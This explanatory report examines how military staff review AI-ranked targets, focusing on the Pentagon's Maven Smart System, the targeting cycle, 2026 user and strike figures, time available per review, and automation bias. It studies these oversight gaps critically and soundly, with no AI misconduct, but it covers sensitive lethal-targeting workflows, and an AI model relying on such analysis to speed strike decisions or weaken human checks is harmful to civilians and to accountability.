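# Human oversight of military users who rely on AI-ranked targets

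## What is an AI-ranked target, and who decides whether to strike it?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Staffs have long done this with maps, photographs and lists. Over the past decade, armed forces have added software that picks out vehicles and buildings in imagery, merges reports from many sensors and proposes ways to strike. A person still makes the formal decision, but how much they decide in practice depends on what they and their colleagues check before the order goes out.

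An AI-ranked target is a possible target that an AI decision-support system has detected, scored, listed or prioritized before a person decides on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a definition in which such a system suggests solutions that a human expert can accept or reject. Anyone with an account on the system is a user, whether or not they work on targets. A reviewer is a user who checks an AI-ranked target before it goes forward. The approver is the commander, or the commander's delegate, with legal authority to order the strike.

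The main American example is Maven Smart System (Maven), which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Interviewed in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson gives the example of five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But Google's algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to Lawfare. By then Palantir had begun building a display for the programme's detections, and that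 prototype became the present system.

### The targeting cycle

Maven speeds up a procedure that is older than Maven. The American version appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the military's manual on targeting. A target, in the manual's sense, is an entity or object that "performs a function for the adversary" and that a commander might act against. So a thing becomes a target well before anyone has decided that striking it would be lawful or sensible. (NATO has a wider definition, which expressly takes in areas and groups of people, and the United States has reserved the right to follow its own.)

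The cycle has six phases, which may overlap:

1. **Aims.** The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, sets the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. The commander also names anyone who may validate targets or approve the final list on the commander's behalf.
2. **Target development.** Intelligence analysts open an electronic folder on each candidate and record what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. If the commander sees a high risk of mistaken identity or of civilian use, intelligence agencies can vet the case. A validation board, or a similar body, then checks candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Those that pass go on a target list, with restrictions where needed. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.
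3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists work out which weapon would produce the desired effect, and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property.
4. **Decision.** The commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, and planners assign forces to it.
5. **Execution.** Units plan the mission, confirm that the target is still what and where the folder describes, and strike.
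6. **Assessment.** Analysts examine the damage and may recommend a second attack.

The lawyer, whose title is staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff in every phase and reviews both the choice of targets and the assignment of forces for legal compliance. This includes checking whether the force has taken precautions in attack, meaning everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. The commander decides whether to strike. Intelligence agencies' vetting responses clarify the risk but don't limit the commander's authority. The decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President only when expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require a person to weigh the casualty estimate, so that it doesn't settle the matter alone.

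"Reviewer" is therefore a role rather than a post in the manual. Both the analyst who confirms an identification and the board member who validates it are reviewers.

American forces use a faster sequence for targets that turn up unexpectedly, usually within the current day's operations: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something, analysts confirm its identity and exact position, and sensors keep it in view. In the "target" step, operations staff validate it, check the restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and obtain approval. The unit then strikes and checks the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold these targets to the same general standards but accept that staffs may know them in less detail. They also warn that the "target" step can be slow because it includes so many requirements. Software that shortens this step shortens a series of checks, only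 some of which are clerical.

### Four machine outputs

News reports often say that AI "selects targets" or "ranks targets". These phrases can mean at least four different things, and checking one of them doesn't mean the others have been checked.

| Output | Example | How it can be wrong | Public evidence that Maven does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | A box around a truck in a satellite image | The truck is a bus, or a real truck gets no box | Strong: demonstrations and official accounts |
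| Scoring a person or place | A number for how likely a man is to be a fighter, or a shed to be an arms store | The score rests on old or irrelevant data | Absent from the demonstrated steps |
| Ordering a list of targets | The arms store goes above the truck on tonight's list | A weak case takes the place of an urgent one | Weak: the board in the demonstration sorts by stage of work |
| Ranking weapons for a chosen target | A vehicle four minutes away goes above an aircraft twenty minutes away | The target is right and the weapon endangers the neighbours | Strong: demonstrations and official accounts |

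Detection software identifies objects in images. A detector that is excellent at finding trucks can't determine whether a particular truck carries rockets or flour, which is the legally relevant question. Scoring is meant to come closer to answering it by combining several kinds of data to estimate what a person or place is. The best-known reported system near this category is Israel's Lavender, which searches large databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues note that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept, so a human choice shapes the system's output before any reviewer sees it.

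The order of targets on a prioritised list matters even if every target is lawful, because the list can hold more targets than the force can strike in a given period. Planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out, so moving a target up the list can bring it above the line. The order probably also affects which folders the staff read most carefully, though this is an inference and the manual does not discuss it.

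Maven's best-documented ranking is of weapons, not targets. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks "candidate assets" (aircraft, vehicles or guns) for a given strike. Al-Monitor (2026) likewise describes a Pentagon demonstration in which the system weighs the available assets and presents a commander with options. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six capabilities, including computer-vision detection and "target management". The list is not exhaustive, and "target management" could cover many functions, but the list is not evidence that Maven scores people or determines which target matters most.

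### One target on Maven's screen

In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the system at a Palantir conference. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted a news report of the talk, and Flecto published a transcript with a list of the steps.

The screen shows a map, over which Stanley could turn feeds such as satellite imagery and flight tracking on and off. A working headquarters has many more feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count. Computer-vision models analyze the imagery and draw a yellow box around each object they classify as a potential target.

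Analysts then review and validate the machine's labels. CSIS writes that they remain responsible for this step and that Maven makes it quick and straightforward. In the demonstration, Stanley told the audience that moving an object from detection to nomination, the point at which it enters the targeting workflow, took a "left click, right click, left click."

The nominated object then appears as a card on a target board, with columns for deliberate targets, dynamic targets, targets in execution and completed targets. The user opens a recommender that compares the available forces, and can adjust whether it optimises for time to target, fuel, munitions or the fit between weapon and target. In the demonstration, the top match was a unit labelled STRYKER1 (a Stryker is an armoured vehicle), 4 minutes and 23 seconds away. After choosing a force, the user can order the strike from the same screen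 and watch its effects through the sensor feeds. The demonstration ended with an assessment that the target was more than 95% destroyed, with no collateral damage.

Having an account does not by itself make someone "the user" at the moment of the order. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed Maven through exercises, describes a workflow that carries a request from intelligence analysts to decision-makers, then to firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command approves the request along the way, and the software can restrict what each person sees by role and clearance.

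A conference demonstration shows what the software's controls do, but it is much weaker evidence of how a headquarters works under pressure. Flecto's list of steps includes no legal review or estimate of civilian harm before the strike. The omission doesn't mean that units skip them, and the exercises that Probasco studied included filtering the candidates down to lawful, valid targets. The demonstration doesn't show whether those checks happen inside Maven or separately, or whether they are rushed.

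Stanley's main boast was that one system now does the work of eight or nine, which people used to link by moving detections between them by hand. Removing those handovers saves time, but each one also put the case in front of someone else. Probasco, however, describes the manual process as full of openings for error, and copying coordinates between systems is an obvious one. CSIS goes further and holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staff numbers, not how often reviewers catch a bad detection.

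### What language models add

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, were added to Maven later. They speed up the work around the decision to strike. Computer vision finds targets in imagery, which Manson says in Bateman and Manson's interview that language models do not do. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that Maven can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe interactive assistants and tools for analysing documents that users upload. Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions at first, but a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 made its future in Maven uncertain.

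Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can process thousands of computer-vision detections, identify patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. This comes closer to judging which targets matter. The evidence for these abilities is one former official's account and Palantir demonstrations, one of which showed planned functions in an invented scenario.

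The figures on speed have less evidence behind them. An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added. Both are fivefold increases, so they may be the same claim, and CSIS gives no measurement to support the official's figure.

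Language models also change what a reviewer has to do. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it, but checking a drafted summary means opening the reports it came from, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI systems often produce plausible but false output rather than failing obviously. Such errors are a bigger problem in a summary than in a box because the summary is harder to check.

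### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone activates it. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governs such weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates go wrong when people apply objections about one kind of system to another. It treats decision support as its own class, with a history going back to the 1970s, and divides it into systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. The worries about decision support concern human judgement: framing, bias, and whether the person still has meaningful control.

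The classes are clearly distinguished on paper, but in practice the difference can come down to one act. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically to the point where an operator approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information by phone or tablet. Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision", a remark Bivens quotes with open hostility in *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. The executive added that this was the current setup. The statement may well be true, but it would be true whether the approver spent two seconds or an hour on the folder.

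### Trusting the machine too much or too little

That approval can go wrong through what researchers call automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst nominates a boxed "launcher" that is really a water tanker. In an error of omission, the user misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody notices the family in the courtyard because no alert appeared over them.

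Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is accurate enough to follow. Kahn and colleagues give a deadly example from 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

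The aim is for users to follow the AI's advice when it is likely to be right and reject it when it is likely to be wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. Telling users to be more sceptical does not achieve this by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything would fail as surely as one who accepts everything. Calibrated reliance is demanding because users must know something about when the machine fails. Soldiers in the exercises that Probasco studied noticed that one algorithm's performance dropped as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because they knew what good output looked like.

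### Who checks the user

Oversight of an AI-ranked target has two layers. In one, the user checks the machine. In the other, someone checks the user.

The board, lawyer and commander who come after the analyst in the targeting cycle mostly review the target through what the analyst passed on, so they do not necessarily provide a second layer of oversight. If the analyst has accepted "rocket launcher" as the label for the water tanker, the board will consider whether striking a rocket launcher fits the commander's guidance, the lawyer will consider whether a rocket launcher is a lawful objective, and the approver will read that both agreed, leaving the original mistake in place. An independent source, such as a second sensor or an analyst who has not seen the machine's label, could catch the mistake, but there may not be time to consult one. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process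 beneath the commander's final call now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

Checking the user means looking at how reviewers behave over many targets. International commitments have so far put more weight on preparing reviewers beforehand. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, goes further and calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" that bias. Detecting it takes more than training, because a supervisor needs records of what reviewers did with the machine's advice and some way of knowing what they should have done. Without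 either, a wrongful strike can leave an accountability gap, in which no person can fairly or legally be held responsible for the harm.

The simplest such record is the rejection rate, the share of machine-ranked targets that reviewers turn down. It is hard to interpret because a rate of one per cent could mean either that the machine is very accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking its recommendations. A supervisor can distinguish between these by using seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations placed in an exercise. Because the supervisor knows the right answer in advance, a reviewer who approves a seeded error has clearly missed a mistake, which the rejection rate alone cannot show.

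## How many people use these systems, and how much must they review?

How closely reviewers can check a target depends partly on the number of reviewers and the number of targets they receive. The Pentagon has released figures for Maven's users and for targets struck, but it appears to have released none for the people who review or approve targets. Any estimate of their workload therefore requires guessing how many people share it.

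### From 20,000 users to more than 100,000

In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that NGA Maven, his agency's tool for analysing imagery, had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January and more than four times as many as in March 2024. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), which reported the speech, treats Maven Smart System as a separate product that draws on many more kinds of data, but CSIS uses 20,000 as the figure for Maven Smart System. The two groups of users probably overlap, but the figure is an uncertain starting point for measuring Maven Smart System's growth.

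James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January. He said the number had passed 100,000 since the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

One official figure is hard to reconcile with these two. In May 2026, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven had over 50,000 users and that the department had seen a fourfold increase. Four times Mazol's January figure would be 200,000. Stanley gave no starting date for the increase, so it may run from 2025 or cover only the forces fighting Iran. CSIS reports a claim by Palantir that allows a rough check, which is that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that pace, 20,000 users in May 2025 would grow to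 about 50,000 in January 2026, 80,000 in May and 127,000 in September. Mazol's numbers are compatible with that growth, and Stanley's "over 50 thousand" is best read as a minimum. Stanley also told the subcommittee that the question now was how to extend this kind of warfare to more than three million users.

The Marine Corps is widening access to the Maven Smart System. Its earlier licence covered only certain commands and worked only on the Pentagon's secret-level network, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has let assigned personnel at any level of the covered commands, which now include the reserves, get accounts on every network they may use. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that an updated plan for putting Maven into use will follow separately,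 so personnel can get accounts before the plan is issued.

NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and that the alliance's security board had cleared it for the classified network. NATO next plans to extend it to the subordinate headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

### The March 2026 order

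On 9 March 2026, ten days into the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year plan, by the end of September. The military was already using Maven in every regional command when he gave the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing strikes, CSIS reports.

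The order also moves administration of Maven from Whitworth's agency to Stanley's office. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing and "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). This accountability is for the programme and doesn't settle who answers for a particular target.

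Emelia Probasco, who studied the Army's use of Maven, thinks the order was mainly a signal to the armed services to organise training and maintenance. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders), she says that formal training had lagged because Maven lacked the status the order gives it. She also doubts that Maven would have grown so fast with more structure. If she is right on both points, the lack of structure that helped Maven gain users also left many of them without formal training.

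A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop about a different worry. The official said Maven currently generates targets for people to review, but as a permanent programme it could become the platform on which the military does the targeting itself, which the official called "a big deal".

### What the user count hides

Some people with Maven accounts may never see a target. The system's newer uses include logistics, supply chains, force readiness, budgeting and simulation, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), which draws on *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. In a 2026 exercise, NATO used its version of Maven to automate the exercise script and the opposing side's responses.

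Some of this work affects targeting indirectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using such software to resupply artillery with ammunition and to plan daily air sorties. But a supply officer who checks shell stocks does not review targets, for example to confirm that a building is a barracks.

The counts also measure different things. Whitworth counted "active" users without defining the word, and Mazol spoke of people "using" Maven. The Marine Corps said about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit, but it did not say how many of them worked on targets.

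Stanley says Maven allows "hundreds of users" to work at the same time on what he calls shared decision resources, which is the closest public figure for the number of people working on shared decisions. Those users could include logisticians as well as targeting staff, and the figure describes how many people can be logged in together, not how many reviewers the military has. More than 50,000 service members took part in the Iran operation. That number is similar to the user count and could be confused with it, but it covers the whole force, including aircrew and sailors.

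DefenseScoop asked all eleven combatant commands, the Pentagon and Palantir about Maven. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and most of the others said little or referred the questions to the Pentagon. The former official found this unconvincing, arguing that a department so worried about secrecy would not post daily videos of its strikes. The objection seems fair for the total number of trained reviewers, since an adversary would probably learn less from that figure, without names or units, than from the videos.

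Growth in users may therefore have added many reviewers or hardly any. If most new accounts went to supply and budget staff, targets per reviewer could have risen sharply while targets per user fell.

### How many targets

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, briefing transcript, 2 March 2026). By 8 April, his total was more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (CNN, *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached*, 2026).

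Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, published running totals in between. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000, its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, gives more than 13,000. Most of these are rounded minimums, so the daily rates below are approximate.

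| Period | Running total at the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | about 6,000 | about 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 11,000+ | about 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 13,000+ | about 220 |

The average for the whole period was about 342 a day, but the first day was roughly three times that. CSIS's explainer presents the opening day as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Caine gave another reason, telling reporters that the opening strikes followed months and in some cases years of planning against that set of targets. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* likewise describes forces working from a long-standing list. The first-day total therefore can't show how quickly Maven's users found and checked new targets, because much of that work was already done.

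The same analysis puts the later pace at 300 to 500 targets a day. It attributes the slowdown to aircraft needing maintenance, crews needing rest and an original target list that was probably running out. New targets take time because analysts have to identify them, validate the identification and prepare an attack. This is modest evidence that checking still slowed the campaign, though the analysis doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of tired crews.

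Several larger or smaller figures measure different things. The figure of 15,000 targets by the fourteenth day includes Israel's strikes, which made up more than half of the total. Central Command's 11,000 combat flights by 28 March and Caine's 10,000 missions by 8 April are not counts of targets, and they aren't directly comparable with each other because one mission can involve several aircraft.

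The totals also don't show how much Maven contributed. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets, which is nearly the whole campaign. "Enabled" could mean that an algorithm found the target, or that a planner used Maven's map to arrange a strike on a bunker that had been on the list for years. No official total separates AI-ranked targets from the rest. The totals count every target that forces hit, including any that proved wrong, but omit the candidates that reviewers rejected. If reviewers rejected any, they must have looked at more than 13,000 candidates.

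Caine called more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets "dynamic targets". An account of his briefing published by Joint Base San Antonio describes these as targets that appear once aircraft are already in the air. They averaged about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. They matter more for reviewers than the first thousand targets because staff usually have to check them within hours or minutes.

In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing and dismissing targets, which is well above any of these rates. That would be 24,000 decisions a day, about 70 times the average rate of strikes in Iran and well above the 5,000 targets a day that GZERO Media reported as Maven's capacity. The figures are easier to reconcile once dismissals are included. A unit that makes 1,000 decisions might strike ten targets and dismiss 990. The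 Army's number is an aim, and Whitworth did not say that any unit had reached it or how anyone would judge the quality of the decisions.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose exercises Probasco studied. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth later claimed that the corps could "match and even exceed" the older cell, and CSET repeated the comparison in 2026. These accounts appear to be based on the same exercises, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

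The result is striking, but the comparison is loose. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, where the enemy hid and sources conflicted, while the smaller cell worked in an exercise two decades later, with better sensors and networks as well as better software. "Performance" also seems to mean efficiency. The published versions give no rate of mistaken identification for either cell, so it is unclear whether 20 people caught as many errors as 2,000 had. The count may also leave out people outside the cell who supplied it with data or maintained its software.

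The published comparison doesn't list the jobs that the other 1,980 people had been doing. The best clue comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, in an interview that CSIS quotes. He recalled that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it.

If Cukor's percentages applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people together spent as much time on analysis as 60 full-time analysts would. A cell of 20 has at most a third of that time, even if software does all the gathering. Cukor was speaking loosely about military intelligence in general, so this calculation is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that removing clerical work may not explain the whole reduction in staff. The rest would have to come from software doing part of the analysis or people doing less of it.

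Some of the clerical work may also have served as an unplanned check, as the old handovers between systems did. To find out what happened to these checks, the Army could list the posts in the 2003 cell that confirmed a target's identity, its position or whether civilians were present. It could then record whether each of those tasks is now done by software, by people outside the cell or by nobody.

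### Seconds per decision

The time available for each target follows from a simple formula:

time per check = (people at work × time available) ÷ (number of targets × people who check each one)

Suppose 20 people share 1,000 decisions in an hour. Each person handles 50, which leaves 72 seconds for each decision. If two people have to check every target separately, each check gets 36 seconds. If only five of the 20 are reviewers, while the others choose weapons and manage sensors, each check gets 18 seconds, even with one check per target. This calculation combines the Army's aim with the size of the exercise cell, and no source reports that a cell of 20 has worked at that pace.

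The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table assumes that one person checks each target and that the stated number of people are on duty at all times.

| Pace | People at work (assumed) | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour, the Army's aim | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the first day in Iran | 20 | 29 minutes |
| 342 targets a day, the 38-day average | 20 | 84 minutes |
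| 342 targets a day, the 38-day average | 200 | 14 hours |

The last two rows differ only in the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon hasn't released. The three Iran rows also count only targets that forces struck. If reviewers had considered ten candidates for every target struck, the 84 minutes would fall to about eight.

None of these averages is a measured review time. An analyst might have spent six hours on a missile depot in 2024 and a commander thirty seconds confirming it in 2026, so an average for the day of the strike would describe neither. Ten teams that each review 34 targets a day can give each target far more attention than one team that reviews 342, although the totals are nearly the same. Work also arrives unevenly, so a team with an average of 84 minutes per target may have nothing to do for half the night and then get fifteen launchers at once.

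Parallel teams help less at the approval stage, because fewer people have legal authority to approve strikes. One person reviewing all 342 targets in a twelve-hour day would have about two minutes for each. In practice, commanders delegate, and they approve lists as well as single targets. The number of people who held this authority during the Iran war is also not public.

Official statements about speed don't show how many people use these systems or how much they must review. Stanley's testimony describes targeting timelines falling from days to seconds, and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East falling from weeks to hours. Whitworth cited an exercise in which the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. These intervals probably cover different stretches of the targeting cycle. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, is more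 careful in a statement that CSET quotes, saying that people always make the final decisions while AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds. All of these figures measure how long a process took, and that time can fall because a file no longer waits in someone's inbox or because someone no longer reads it.

### Can faster gathering free time for judgement?

Maven's defenders reasonably reply that if analysts spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information, as Cukor says, software that collects it faster should leave them more time to think. Stanley adds that the software spares them the fatigue of watching drone video all day. A rested analyst with all the evidence on one screen could well judge better in ten minutes than an exhausted one in an hour.

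Whether that happens depends on what commanders do with the time saved. In Cukor's proportions, an analyst who needs ten hours for each target spends 9 hours and 42 minutes on gathering and 18 minutes on analysis. If software cut the gathering to one hour, the analyst could spend nine hours analysing the same target, which is the only option that gives each target more human judgement. The analyst could instead keep to 18 minutes of analysis and finish seven or eight targets in ten hours, or a commander could cut the staff and keep the output the same.

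The public evidence points mostly to the other two. The exercise cell did the old cell's work with about a hundredth of the people, and the Army wants far more decisions per hour. Neither fact proves that reviewers in Iran had less time per target than their predecessors, since nobody has published review times for either group. But when officials have described Maven's gains, they have cited speed, staff numbers and targets struck, not longer review.

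## Why do users accept wrong machine recommendations and reject right ones?

Reviewers are more likely to make mistakes when they have less time for each target. They may approve a water tanker as a launcher or reject a real launcher, and the machine's advice can contribute to either error. Most of the experimental evidence concerns people with no expertise in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 tested novices and two tested people who knew the field or the AI. The evidence that the mechanisms below exist is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much they affect trained targeting staff.

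### Advice in place of a search

A reviewer without software has to look for evidence before deciding. When software has already put an answer on the screen, it is tempting to act as if someone had done that work. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who described automated output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the advice as a shortcut.

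According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up. He could see little about why the machine had flagged them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer using the same words, so this is probably the same person. His speed doesn't prove that he was wrong, because quick acceptance was reasonable if the screen showed him clear pictures of tanks. Neither account includes the number of bad detections he accepted.

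In a case that came to light in September 2026, American forces in the Iran war prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks this looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but that may be premature because the public reporting doesn't establish how the analyst used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

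### When errors are rare

An analyst who has checked 300 folders and found nothing wrong reasonably concludes that checking the next one will probably waste five minutes. Attention therefore drops, and it drops most when the machine is rarely wrong.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy was steady than when it varied between high and low. Users probably stay more aware that an aid can fail when its accuracy varies. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy itself makes automation bias more likely, but the finding they quote is a little narrower, because it compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy.

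The number of uncaught errors depends on two things:

uncaught errors = wrong recommendations × share that reviewers miss

Suppose a machine makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and reviewers miss 40 per cent of them, so 40 get through. Engineers then halve the machine's errors to 50, but reviewers relax and miss 80 per cent, so 40 still get through. If reviewers relaxed any further, more errors would get through with the better machine than with the worse one. This effect has a limit, because if a machine makes only ten errors in 1,000, no more than ten can get through, even if nobody checks. Better software is still worth having, but a commander who assumes that reviewers will stay as alert as before will overestimate the gain.

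### Time pressure, first answers and list order

Horowitz and Kahn consider the effect of time pressure on automation bias settled enough that they didn't test it again. Agreeing with a label takes a second, while looking for evidence against it takes minutes, so time pressure mainly reduces checking. Heavy workload has much the same effect, since an analyst with six feeds open can't study any of them for long. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that users accepted wrong advice less often when forced to pause before deciding, although the pauses didn't stop them from rejecting good advice.

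Anchoring is the habit of starting from the first answer offered and moving too little away from it. An analyst who sees an unlabelled shape has to ask what it is. If a yellow box already marks it as a launcher, the analyst is more likely to ask whether there is any reason to disagree, and it is easier to answer no to that question.

The 18th Airborne Corps may have had analysts see the machine's label before giving their own judgment, even when checking their work. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports a talk by Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander. He described sessions in which staff stand over the analysts while the machine labels an object a tank and the analyst then says, "Yes, that's a tank." If he described the procedure exactly, it is a weak test of what the analyst would have seen without the label. Laboratory studies usually use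 the opposite order. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a similar multi-step design. Most published results may therefore understate anchoring among people who see the label first.

A target's position in the ranked list probably also affects whether reviewers accept it, though this is mostly inference. A reviewer may take third place out of 200 as evidence that the identification is sound, when the software put the target there because it was urgent or valuable. If the team has time to review only 50 folders, it neither approves nor rejects a real launcher ranked 140th, and this error of omission does not show up in the rejection rate.

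### The cost of disagreeing

An interface can make it easier to accept a detection than to dispute it, even if nobody designed it to. In the Pentagon's demonstration, three clicks moved a detection into the targeting workflow. Disputing a detection can mean finding older imagery, asking for another drone pass or phoning an analyst in another headquarters. Someone who does this twenty times a night will fall behind a colleague who doesn't.

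Fear of blame can also make users rely too little on machines. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) describes imagery agencies where analysts are personally accountable for their judgements and so prefer to confirm everything by hand. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes that they treat automation as advisory "even when models outperform human-only workflows". She also sees professional anxiety, because analysts whose standing depends on spotting things may wonder what their role is if a machine spots them first.

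Pierson is arguing for wider adoption, so her account of the resistance is not neutral, but it is compatible with the example of the officer who clicks accept. In an agency that produces finished intelligence, a false identification with an analyst's name on it has serious consequences, while a day's delay often doesn't. In a cell hunting a launcher that may drive away, everyone notices a delay. The same person could plausibly under-rely on the machine in the agency and over-rely on it in the cell.

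### Why people turn down good advice

Users sometimes have good reason to reject a machine's recommendations. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. The detections were wrong more than half the time, so this was hardly algorithm aversion. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. An operator who had disconnected the system would have missed that person.

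Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system once they had seen it fail. They also cite evidence that people who are very confident in their own ability reject machine advice too often, while those with low confidence accept it too readily. Their own theory is that reliance also depends on knowledge of AI. People who know nothing about it tend to avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to relying on it as much as its accuracy warrants. Their survey experiment on identifying aircraft supported this pattern.

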